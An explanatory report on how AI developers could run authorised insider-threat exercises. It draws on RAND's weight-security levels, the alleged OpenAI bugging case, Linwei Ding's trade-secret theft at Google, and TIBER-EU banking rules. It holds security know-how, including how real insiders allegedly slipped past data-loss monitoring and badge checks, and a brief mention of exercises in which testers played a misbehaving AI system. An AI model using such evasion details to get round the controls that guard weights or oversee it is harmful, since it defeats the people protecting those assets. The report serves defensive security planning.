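# Simulated insider exercises for testing personnel and access controls at AI developers

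## What is a simulated insider exercise, and why would an AI developer run one?

A simulated insider exercise is an authorised test of whether an organisation can stop, or at least notice, someone who misuses the access it gave them. In some exercises, a professional tester uses an ordinary employee's account and badge to try to reach something the job does not call for. In others, an employee agrees to play the thief, or someone posing as a hostile recruiter contacts employees to see whether they refuse and report it. Nuclear sites, airports, government agencies and banks have run these or similar tests. Companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) have published little about whether they do the same.

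In a simulated insider exercise, the people who play the adversary are called the red team. A small control team inside the company knows about the exercise, supervises it and can stop it. Written rules of engagement set out what the testers may do, to whom, for how long and when they must stop. The testers usually go after a dummy asset, a harmless file or object that stands in for the sensitive one, so that nothing sensitive is lost if they succeed.

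### Who counts as an insider

An insider is an employee, contractor or partner with legitimate access who could misuse it, knowingly or not. The familiar kind is the malicious insider, such as an engineer who copies confidential designs to start a rival firm. A careless insider means no harm but pastes confidential code into an outside website, or holds a secure door open for a stranger whose hands are full. A coerced insider acts under pressure, such as a threat to a relative abroad. Sometimes the employee does nothing, and an attacker logs in with their stolen password.

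That last attacker is technically an outsider, but in the company's systems the activity looks like an employee's account doing things it is permitted to do, so much the same controls have to catch it. The other cases call for different remedies. Background checks at hiring may screen out some malicious people, but they do little about coercion that begins three years later. A safe and discreet way to ask for help would probably do more for someone being coerced.

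Most familiar security measures, such as firewalls, login checks and front-desk guards, keep out people who do not belong, but insiders are authorized to pass them. Protection against insiders depends on how narrowly the company limits each person's access, whether anyone monitors how people use it, and whether colleagues report anything that seems odd. Narrow access slows research in a way that a firewall does not, because researchers work faster when they can read each other's code and join each other's meetings. A company under competitive pressure therefore has an ongoing reason to leave access broad.

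### What there is to take, and what protects it

An AI developer's most discussed asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in files that the company loads onto its servers to answer users' questions. Someone who copied those files could run the model on their own hardware without the company's restrictions on its use, and the company could not take the copy back.

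Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. An example would be discovering that training on data in a certain order gives the same performance with half the computation. A large model's weights take up a lot of storage, so a company can try to protect them by measuring and limiting how much data leaves its systems. An insight may be only a sentence long, so a person can memorize it and leave without copying any data.

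Access controls are the technical and physical rules that decide who may reach an asset and what they may do with it. A company might let only one small team open the storage that holds the model weights, and require a second person to approve any export, which is known as multi-party authorisation. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5, with each level matched to a stronger attacker. Personnel controls cover vetting, training, monitoring and reporting. For example, a company might require employees to declare any second job, though this rule works only if someone reads the declarations.

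### The forms an exercise can take

| Form | What happens | Controls it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tester with employee-level access | A red team member receives the account, device, badge and permissions of a real job and tries to reach a sensitive asset | Limits on access, monitoring, physical security, speed of response |
| Trusted employee acting as the insider | A member of staff agrees to play the thief, using their own access and knowledge of the company | The same, plus second approvals and colleagues' willingness to question someone they know |
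| Staged approach | Someone posing as an outsider asks an employee for help or information | Training, refusal, reporting, and what the security team does with a report |
| Staged temptation | The company gives an employee an artificial chance to break a rule and records what happens | Whether people keep the rule when nobody seems to be watching |
| Planted applicant | A tester applies for a job under a false or altered identity | Identity, reference and background checks, and limits on new starters' access |

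A company that only lends testers an account will learn much more about its systems than about its people. Real insiders are dangerous because colleagues trust them and answer their questions, and a newcomer with a borrowed badge lacks that trust. Using a trusted employee fixes this, but it means asking that person to deceive their colleagues. The staged temptation is the most delicate of the five, because the person who "fails" it has really broken a rule, and the company then has to decide what to do about them.

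Suppose a developer has a rule that bulk copying of confidential files should set off an alert. In an insider exercise, someone with an insider's access copies a set of dummy files, and the control team finds out whether the alert went off and whether anyone read it. Companies also have cheaper ways to examine their defences, which are easy to confuse with an insider exercise. In a document review, an auditor confirms that the rule exists on paper and that the company has bought the software. In a tabletop discussion, managers talk through an imagined theft, and may discover that two of them each thought the other would receive the alert. In an ordinary penetration test, hired hackers try to break in from outside the company, and often count it a success when they obtain the kind of access an insider starts with.

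Some penetration tests also start from inside the network, so the line between them and insider exercises is blurry. It seems reasonable to call a test an insider exercise when the tester has the access of a particular real job and the company wants to know whether anyone would notice that access being misused.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 13 October 2026 a federal court unsealed a criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations described below have not been tested at trial.

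According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), a press release on the complaint, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on about 30 September in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it, concealed in toilet paper, on about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. Camera footage allegedly showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he was not authorized to enter it or join meetings there. Those meetings often covered proprietary research, product plans and the company's dealings with government.

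*OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of a release by the local US attorney, includes further allegations. Before 28 September, prosecutors say, Alfozan used a productivity tool to look up OpenAI's building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. On 5 October he allegedly entered the conference room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, they say, he left a bag in another room, where OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his identity card and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

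OpenAI dismissed him. In a statement, the company said it had used its own AI models to trace the device's origin and had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*, 2026). His lawyer has called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026).

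Alfozan faces one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. He is not charged with espionage. His trial will begin on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). On 24 November, magistrate judge Alex Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Tse said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* (The Jerusalem Post).

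Prosecutors had opposed the release. They said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). The defence said in its motion for release, filed the week before, that prosecutors had admitted to finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

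The device behind the television at OpenAI was discovered about two days after it was installed in September. But if prosecutors are right that the recordings run through the whole month, someone had been recording inside the company for weeks before that device was found.

An exercise could have tested how often an engineer with no business in the executive conference room could go in before something or someone stopped them. A tester with an ordinary engineer's badge and a harmless dummy device would have shown whether the lock worked, whether people in the corridor asked questions, and how long the device stayed in place. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after the arrest, researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. That seems right but incomplete, because the sensitive information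 here was what people said in the room, and file permissions would not have done much to protect it from a microphone.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The second case has gone to trial. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. His work included software for the data centres where the company trains large AI models, and he had access to confidential information about their hardware and software. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which summarises the March 2024 indictment, Ding began copying files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022. He continued at intervals until 2 May 2023, allegedly uploading more than 500 files in total.

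The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* puts the total at more than two thousand pages, based on the evidence at trial. The pages covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. In the terms used above, the trade secrets were know-how for building models rather than model weights.

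In June 2022, a young Chinese technology company offered Ding the post of chief technology officer. He was in China from late October 2022 until late March 2023, where he joined meetings to raise money for the company. By the end of May 2023, he had also founded his own company. According to the indictment, Google did not know about it. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

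The indictment also describes two controls that apparently failed. Google's data loss prevention software is meant to flag confidential material as it leaves the network, but Ding allegedly copied the files in a way that it did not catch. The badge reader at a Google building did not check who was holding a badge, and in December 2023 Ding allegedly let a colleague scan his so that he seemed to be at work in the United States while he was in China.

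Neither of the department's press releases explains how Google noticed. It seems to have taken a long time, since the uploads ended in the spring of 2023 and Ding was still an employee in December.

Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents did not legally qualify as trade secrets, and that prosecutors and Google were turning the company's rules for employees into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

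On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

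Google could have tested whether anyone would notice an engineer steadily copying documents they were entitled to read into a personal account, and after how many files. A tester in a job like Ding's would have copied dummy documents over some weeks. Tighter permissions would not have answered this question, because Ding needed much of the material for his work. His undeclared second job is harder to test this way, because simulating five months abroad as another firm's chief technology officer is impractical. An ordinary check of outside employment and travel would probably work better.

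Judge Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He was explaining why it did not look like collusion with a government. But the theft still went on for about a year at one of the most technically capable companies in the world, and a patient insider with professional help would presumably do better.

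### Why real cases are not enough

The main reason for a developer to stage a theft instead of studying real ones is that the public record includes only thefts that somebody caught. Prosecutors say OpenAI's staff found two recorders, but nobody can tell from this how many other devices or copied files went unnoticed there or at any other company. In an exercise, the red team records everything it does, so the company can compare that record with what its security staff saw and count what they missed.

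Punishing theft is also a weak substitute for detecting it early. Ding was sentenced more than four years after his first upload, and a sentence can't undo what a competitor has learned from a stolen chip design. The theft of model weights could be worse, since a single copy is enough to run the model.

However, a company may have good reason to delay an exercise. If it already knows that every engineer's badge opens the executive conference room, it should restrict that access before paying anyone to test it. A company learns the most from an exercise when it believes a control works but has never watched someone try to get past it.

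## What do security standards ask for, and what have AI developers reported doing?

The idea that AI developers should test themselves against insiders comes largely from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND offers the levels as a guide for security teams and calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so its recommendations do not oblige any company to run a test. The levels matter mainly because they are specific and because at least one developer has since written them into its own policy.

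### Tests that start from an employee

SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professional hackers who choose their targets opportunistically. SL2 already includes some testing. An accredited outside firm tries to break in before the company treats the system as secure. The security team also sends colleagues phishing messages designed to trick them into giving away a password, so that it can find and teach those who ignore the rules.

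Both tests simulate an attack by an outsider. RAND excludes insiders from SL2, though it warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company can therefore meet SL2 without checking whether one of its own engineers could copy the weights.

Insiders first appear at SL3, alongside criminal hacking groups and industrial spies. RAND groups these attackers because defending against them takes a similar investment, though it acknowledges that the defences only partly overlap. At this level, RAND wants an "elite", well-funded outside red team to test the system. The team gets the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials, and can ask for any other access that would let it test a different part of the system.

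RAND spends one sentence on the insider part of this. It does not specify whose credentials the team should get, and a test using a recruiter's account would be very different from one using the account of an engineer who maintains the training servers. It also does not specify whether the team should find weaknesses or test whether anyone notices its activity. The generous access is better suited to finding weaknesses, because a team that has read all the code will probably find more of them in a month than one that has not. But few real employees know as much, so the team's success mostly shows what an unusually well-informed insider could do.

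RAND defines failure more clearly. At SL3, a company needs two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails. The red team tests each layer separately, and the system fails if either layer does. Suppose the two layers are limits on who can open the weight storage and an alarm that stops copying. If a tester with an engineer's account gets past the limits but the alarm stops the copying, the system fails under RAND's rule, though many companies would call that a success.

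The other SL3 controls are specific enough to test. Even staff with permission to work on the weights cannot read them directly and must use restricted software. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 to use them freely inside an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. A full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

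RAND describes one arrangement in which an approved researcher may take out 1 gigabyte of data a month. Some frontier models took up a terabyte or more in 2024, so one researcher would need over 80 years to remove a whole model of that size. RAND still advises a wide safety margin, because part of a model may be worth stealing.

These limits may be hard to keep. RAND notes that much existing software for debugging and for studying how models work internally gives full access to the weights, which would break the limits. A company could formally adopt SL3 and then make exceptions for the researchers who need those tools. A list of permissions would show how many exceptions there are, and an insider exercise would test whether anyone notices when someone abuses one.

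### Tests of whether staff speak up

RAND also calls for SL3 companies to give staff clear guidelines for reporting suspicious activity, "preferably including active red-teaming attempts" by the security team to see whether staff report it. This comes close to a staged approach, but RAND does not say whether the attempt should be a fake email, a stranger at the door or a recruiter offering money, which would test quite different things.

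To show why reporting matters, RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The figure covers only convicted employees, so it doesn't measure how often colleagues notice similar behaviour in people who have done nothing wrong. A security team that encourages reporting will have to handle reports about those people too.

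The other SL3 measures for personnel are more conventional. The company checks the background of every employee, and every six months it screens those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. It also tells staff that it monitors how they use the weights, hoping to deter misuse. RAND adds honeypots, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server. A honeypot resembles the dummy asset in an exercise, but it stays in place and is meant to catch real thieves. RAND concedes that many experts think honeypots do not work.

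### Tests that start from the weights

SL4 should withstand most ordinary operations by leading state-backed hacking groups and intelligence agencies. At this level, the red team needs a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services, and it tests the physical security of the site where the weights are stored.

Two further tests at SL4 start inside that protected environment and test for ways out. In the first, the company installs software that continually tries to send itself to the internet, to check that the isolation holds. In the second, people start from the server and look for ways information could leave, which the company then closes.

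Neither test covers how a thief reached the server. This omission makes sense if the company assumes a determined state will eventually recruit or coerce somebody with access, and wants to know how much that person could steal. The tests reveal little about whether colleagues would have noticed anything odd beforehand.

RAND's SL4 relies on closer supervision of people. Everyone with access to the company's internal systems is covered by a programme like the one the US government requires for classified information. Those with direct access to the weights face something like the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses to decide who may work with nuclear weapons. RAND includes some monitoring of these employees and, if the company can get it, support from counterintelligence agencies. Changes to the software that guards the weights must also wait, for example 24 hours, before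 approval. The delay gives colleagues time to object if someone has taken over several employees' devices and is using them to approve their own changes overnight.

SL5, which RAND judged unachievable in 2024, adds supervision of everyone who physically reaches the weights, but no new insider test.

### What is "integrity testing"?

RAND's SL4 list also includes "occasional employee integrity testing", but a company would have to guess what this means. Psychologists use the term for questionnaires, often given to job applicants, about attitudes to theft, lying and similar behavior. Police forces use it for staged temptations, such as leaving cash where an officer will find it.

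RAND does not say whether it means questionnaires or staged temptation, and its brief explanation is consistent with either. It describes the "predictive reliability" of the different approaches as unclear, which is how people usually talk about questionnaires. It also says that at least some forms of testing deter misconduct, which fits staged temptation better, since employees who suspect that an opportunity may be a trap have a reason not to take it. RAND lists the measure under the filtering and monitoring of personnel, separately from the red-team tests, which perhaps favours the questionnaire.

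One short phrase in RAND's advice covers both questionnaires and staged temptations, so a company could claim to have followed the advice by doing either. This is odd, because a questionnaire takes an hour and annoys a few people, while a staged temptation may lead to a disciplinary hearing.

### How good is the basis for these recommendations?

RAND drew mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs. Twelve came from national security agencies or the information security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier developers. Only two specialised in insider threats, although some of the national security officials presumably knew the subject well. The levels are therefore based on expert judgment about what would be necessary, rather than on trials at AI companies that compared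 tested and untested defences.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed more deeply about the levels above that. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable.

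According to RAND, the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. RAND does not say whether integrity testing was one of them, but it seems likely, since such testing treats trusted colleagues as suspects. The test with employee credentials is easier to justify because it belongs to SL3 and burdens ordinary staff much less.

### Know-how is harder to test than weights

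RAND designed all of these tests around model weights, but the alleged recordings at OpenAI and the files that Linwei Ding took from Google involved conversations, plans and engineering know-how. A developer that followed the 2024 recommendations closely might still have missed both incidents.

RAND has since defined five further levels for protecting algorithmic insights, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). According to the report, better algorithms halved the computation a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who stole the right ideas could save years of work.

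The experts they consulted rated spying through human contacts, and exploiting weaknesses in a company's personnel and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability, from amateurs to major states. Listening to a talkative researcher at a conference, for example, takes no hacking skill. By contrast, basic defences should stop an amateur from stealing model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out employees who let things slip in casual conversation as a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address.

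Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know all of it. The third level adds an insider-threat programme, formal classification of data and separated networks, and they think a developer could do this and still be recognisable as a company. The fourth and fifth levels add measures such as vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these might need the government's help.

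To protect its insights, a company first has to meet a suitable level for its weights and then add these measures. A developer aiming for the third level in both would therefore be subject to the 2024 test with employee credentials. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also let companies mix levels. In their example, a company chooses the fourth level for weights and the second for insights because it thinks the weights are the more likely target. The two criminal cases suggest that such a company could be wrong about which is the more likely target.

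Exercises about know-how would also be harder to score than exercises about model weights, in which the tester either gets a dummy file out of the company or doesn't. In a know-how exercise, a tester in an ordinary job would read shared documents and sit in on meetings, and someone would then have to judge how much the tester had learned beyond what the job required.

### What governments ask for

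On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. That access is subject to "insider-risk" requirements, among others. These requirements seem to concern the safe handling of models that developers have shared, and the order does not ask developers to test their own staff or access controls. This part of the order also cannot be used to create a mandatory licence for new models.

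The framework might contain more detail, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government was not publishing it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the insider-risk requirements are or whether they include a test.

Two more documents followed on 29 September. One was an executive order that has no bearing on insiders. It told the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", according to Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The other was an accord between Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

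The accord described in detail in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it independently, and a board committee oversees them all. The terms concern dangerous capabilities and models that hack into other systems. They do not mention employees who misuse their access or the theft of weights.

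A company could still use the same arrangement for insider exercises, though the accord does not require them. The auditor judges whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and testing from an employee's account would be a sensible way to find out.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against people inside and outside the company. The law lets developers choose their methods and does not require an insider test.

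The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for more. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the safety and security chapter, a company has to state which attackers its security should withstand, including insiders. The chapter also calls for background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, training in how to recognise and report insider threats, and red-teaming of the company's security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

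### What the developers say

AI developers' own policies have tended to include more about which attackers the companies plan for than about how they test their defences. Companies revise these policies often, so each statement below describes a policy as of the date given.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a security standard that covered threats from criminal groups and many of the company's own employees. It excluded insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request more access. The standard therefore left out engineers with that kind of access, whom an insider exercise would most usefully imitate. Anthropic also planned periodic independent testing by expert red-teamers, but such tests do not have to start from inside the company.

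Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 matched dangerous capabilities to RAND security levels of SL2 or higher. For the capabilities matched to SL2, the attackers that level covers do not include insiders.

xAI's framework of August 2025 aimed to stop a motivated attacker who was not working for a state. A disgruntled employee could fit that description, though an employee starts with advantages that most such attackers lack. Meta's framework of February 2025 promised to restrict its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and to protect them from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. OpenAI said in June 2024 that outside consultancies had tested its security controls, which leaves open whether the testers ever started with an employee's access.

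None of these statements reports the result of an insider exercise, though the companies may have run one. RAND accepts that developers hold security information they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally", and at SL4 it tells them to treat the details of how they protect their weights as sensitive. A company that followed this advice might test itself every year and publish nothing, so outsiders could not tell it from a company that had never run a test. Developers could fix much of this by publishing the date of a test, who carried it out and what kind of access the testers had, which would be of little help to a thief.

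In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI in which outsiders with weeks of internal access played a misbehaving AI system rather than a human employee.

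## How does a test work when the tester is given an employee's access?

The most detailed public rules for a supervised covert test come from European banking, and an AI developer could borrow most of them. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), named for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming, describes how hired testers attack a bank's live systems while almost nobody at the bank knows about the test. National authorities choose whether to adopt the framework. However, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms that regulators select to run a similar test at least every three years, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

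The detailed legal rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). They follow TIBER-EU closely, and the central banks revised TIBER-EU in early 2025 to match them, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025). The ECB (2025) reminds the banks it supervises that only the law is binding and that it takes precedence where the two differ.

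Bank testers normally start outside and have to break in, whereas testers in an insider exercise have an employee's access from the start. Under the TIBER-EU rules for testing banks, contracts should forbid testers from blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees, so testers cannot find out whether an engineer would sell a password. A company can instead give the tester an engineer's access, assume that a bribe worked, and test what happens next.

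### Choosing the asset and the job

Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether an employee could steal the weights of an unreleased model. In a TIBER-EU test, the bank sets at least one "flag", a specific objective for the testers, for each system it wants to test. The developer's flag might be to get a copy of the weights off the company's network. If the aim were vaguer, such as finding out how secure the weights are, people could disagree afterwards about whether the testers had succeeded.

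The next step is to decide whom the testers will imitate. A bank has to hire an outside threat intelligence firm, which researches who might attack the bank and how, then drafts scenarios based on those attackers. The bank picks at least three, one of which can be more speculative. Using these scenarios makes it harder for testers to repeat the tricks they know best. An AI developer could start with court records. Linwei Ding's uploads from Google suggest a scenario in which an engineer copies a little at a time for months, which would be a very different test from one in which the engineer takes everything on their last day.

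The company also has to choose which job's access to give the tester. Testing with a new hire's account shows what almost every employee can reach, including anything the company left open by accident. A senior engineer who maintains the training servers can get much closer to the weights, so permissions will block little of what the tester tries, and the exercise mostly tests monitoring. It probably makes sense to start with the new hire's account. If that account can reach the weights, the company has a problem with hundreds of accounts and doesn't need to test the senior ones yet.

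### The control team

The control team has to exist before the tester gets an account, because its members will arrange that account. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) advises keeping the team as small as possible. The team's lead needs the authority to take full control of the test, and direct access to senior management. The team usually includes a top executive, who has little to do unless something goes wrong. Members must also be able to find out what the security staff have detected, since those staff do not know the attack is a test.

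Based on the ECB's estimates of weekly hours, the lead of a bank's control team would spend roughly 400 to 950 hours on a test over about 60 weeks, and each of the other members would spend 250 to 530. An insider exercise with one scenario should take far less time. Control team members sign confidentiality agreements, partly for their own protection, because they have to keep doing their normal jobs without making colleagues suspicious.

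The team that knows about the exercise should stay small, but an insider exercise adds people to it. The security staff may come to suspect a named person, so the team should probably include a lawyer and someone from human resources. It should leave out the manager who investigates suspicious employees, because that manager's reaction is part of the test.

At banks, a test manager from a public authority also checks the control team, the scenarios and the plan, and can refuse to certify the test if the bank does not run it properly. An AI developer could hire an outside expert to do the same and report to the board, but the company could ignore or replace that expert.

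### The account, the device and the badge

The tester should get the same access as a real employee in the job. This may be more than the job description suggests, because people keep permissions from old projects. A tester with only the official permissions would make the company look safer than it is. At SL3, RAND advises that nobody should have permanent access to the weights, so people have to renew their permissions periodically. The tester should have to request renewals like everyone else. If the control team quietly grants them, the exercise won't test the renewal process.

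The company can create an account for an invented employee or borrow a real employee's account. Inventing an employee is simpler, but a new account has no history against which software can check for unusual behavior. Borrowing a real account avoids this problem, but the account contains the owner's private messages, and the owner will be the first suspect if the security staff notice anything. The company would need the owner to agree to the tester having access to those messages and to the risk of being suspected.

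The organizers also have to decide who should use the account. The ECB strongly encourages banks to hire outside testers, and the most significant banks cannot use their own staff. One reason is that employees already know what the bank can detect. That knowledge is an unfair advantage when the test imitates a foreign hacker, but it is realistic in an insider exercise because a real insider would have it too. However, employees may hesitate to embarrass a colleague. A reasonable compromise is to hire outsiders and brief them on what someone in the job would know.

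### Dummy assets and decoys

TIBER-EU tests run on live systems, and the ECB warns that they can crash those systems or expose data. An AI developer can avoid some of this risk by using a dummy asset, such as a large file of random numbers in place of the weights.

The dummy file has to resemble the weights in the ways the controls depend on. If the company limits how much data can leave its network, the file should be about as big as the real one. If the company's software scans for a confidentiality label, the file needs that label. It also has to sit behind the same protections as the weights, because taking it from a less protected place wouldn't test those protections.

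The same kind of file can serve as a permanent decoy, the honeypot in RAND's SL3. RAND recommends decoys because every defence can fail, and a decoy may reveal the thief before the harm is irreversible. It also recommends that most employees not know which decoys are in use. It does not explain why some experts doubt that decoys work.

A decoy catches people who go looking around, so it may miss an insider who already knows where everything is. Ding copied documents he could open for his work, so a fake chip design on a forgotten server would probably not have caught him. A decoy seems more useful against a new hire or an outsider with a stolen password. It is also cheap, and an alert from it deserves attention because it has few innocent explanations.

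An insider exercise can provide some evidence of how well a company's decoys work. If testers in three different jobs all reach the dummy weights without touching a decoy, the company should not rely much on its decoys. But it shouldn't make a decoy the tester's target, because the exercise would then test the decoy's alarm instead of the protection around the weights.

### Rules of engagement

Before the test starts, the testers write a plan for the control team to approve. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the plan should list the techniques the testers may and may not use, state the ethical limits on deceiving staff, and explain how the testers will protect people's privacy and log their own actions. The contracts should also forbid destroying equipment, touching systems outside the agreed scope and disclosing the results.

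Privacy needs more attention in an insider exercise, because a tester with an engineer's access can read much that is unrelated to the test. The rules could let the tester show that a folder opens but forbid reading its contents. They should also limit lying. Claiming to have forgotten a badge is a small lie, but inventing a sick child to get a colleague's help exploits their kindness, and they will remember it. The tester should carry a letter with the control team's phone number in case a guard stops them.

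The company also has to decide whether to tell staff about the test. DORA tests are covert because, according to the European Commission, security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. An announced test can still show whether a locked folder is really locked, since that does not depend on how alert staff are, but it is much less useful for finding out whether anyone would notice a theft. A company could also tell staff that it runs such exercises without saying when. This seems fairer to them and, if the exercises are rare, probably makes the tests only slightly less realistic.

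### Helping a tester who gets stuck

The active part of a bank's test lasts at least 12 weeks. Real attackers may have months to prepare and can break the law, so the ECB allows the bank to help testers who get stuck. This help, which the ECB calls a "leg-up", can be information, such as how a system works, or access, such as a login to the internal network. The testers and the control team agree beforehand which leg-ups the testers may need, who will provide them and by when. The control team and the test manager then approve each one, and the testers list them in their report. A leg-up should not give the testers the flag or switch off a security control.

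An insider exercise already gives the tester a large advantage, the employee's account, so the company may be reluctant to give more help. But suppose the tester has a new hire's account and finds in the second week that it cannot open the storage that holds the dummy weights. The control team should record that the access control worked. It could then give the tester an account that can open the storage, and use the remaining ten weeks to find out whether anyone notices the copying. The report would have to describe both stages, because saying only that the tester copied the weights would leave out that a new hire could not.

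### Telling the test from a real attack

Before a bank's test starts, the testers give the control team the web domains, email addresses and file fingerprints (short codes computed from a file's contents) that they expect to use. If the security staff raise an alarm, the control team can check whether the activity belongs to the test or may be a real attack.

Checking whether an alarm came from the test is harder in an insider exercise, because the tester mostly does ordinary things from an ordinary account. The control team needs an up-to-date log of the tester's actions. The ECB requires meetings at least weekly during a bank's test and recommends daily ones. Two members of the control team should check each alarm together, because one person who could dismiss any alarm as part of the test could easily hide a real theft.

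The control team otherwise lets the security staff respond as they would to a real attack. The ECB advises the team to step in only if the response would harm the business or draw in outsiders unnecessarily, for example if the staff are about to shut down critical servers or file a police report. In an insider exercise, it should also step in before anyone accuses or suspends an employee who has done nothing wrong.

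If the security staff catch the tester early, the control team can pause the test or explain the activity with a cover story, such as a routine penetration test. As a last resort, banks can tell the security staff about the test and have them cooperate with the testers, which the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) calls limited purple teaming. The name comes from mixing the red team (the testers) with the blue team (the defenders). In one version, called "catch-and-release", the security staff report what they detect, the testers confirm that it was theirs, and the staff unblock the account so that the test can continue. The company can still learn whether its tools detect the later steps, but not how long the staff would take to notice them unprompted.

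If a real attack happens during the test, the control team may have to reveal the test so that the security staff can tell the two apart, or postpone the rest of the test.

### Stopping, cleaning up and comparing notes

The control team can stop a test at any time. Afterwards, the testers remove any tools they installed, the bank changes any passwords they obtained, and the testers delete the bank's data once they have finished their reports. The ECB suggests that the technical clean-up ideally wait until after the joint reviews, which can be up to ten weeks later. For an insider exercise, it would be safer to keep the logs but disable the account and badge on the last day, because a real thief could exploit an unused account with an engineer's permissions.

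The security staff now learn that there was a test. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the security staff's report is due within ten weeks of the end of the test. In a "replay", the two groups go through the attack step by step, and the testers explain what else they could have done with more time. In a second joint session, the groups discuss or try alternatives, including things they had no chance to test. The bank then writes a plan for fixing the weaknesses, with someone responsible for each.

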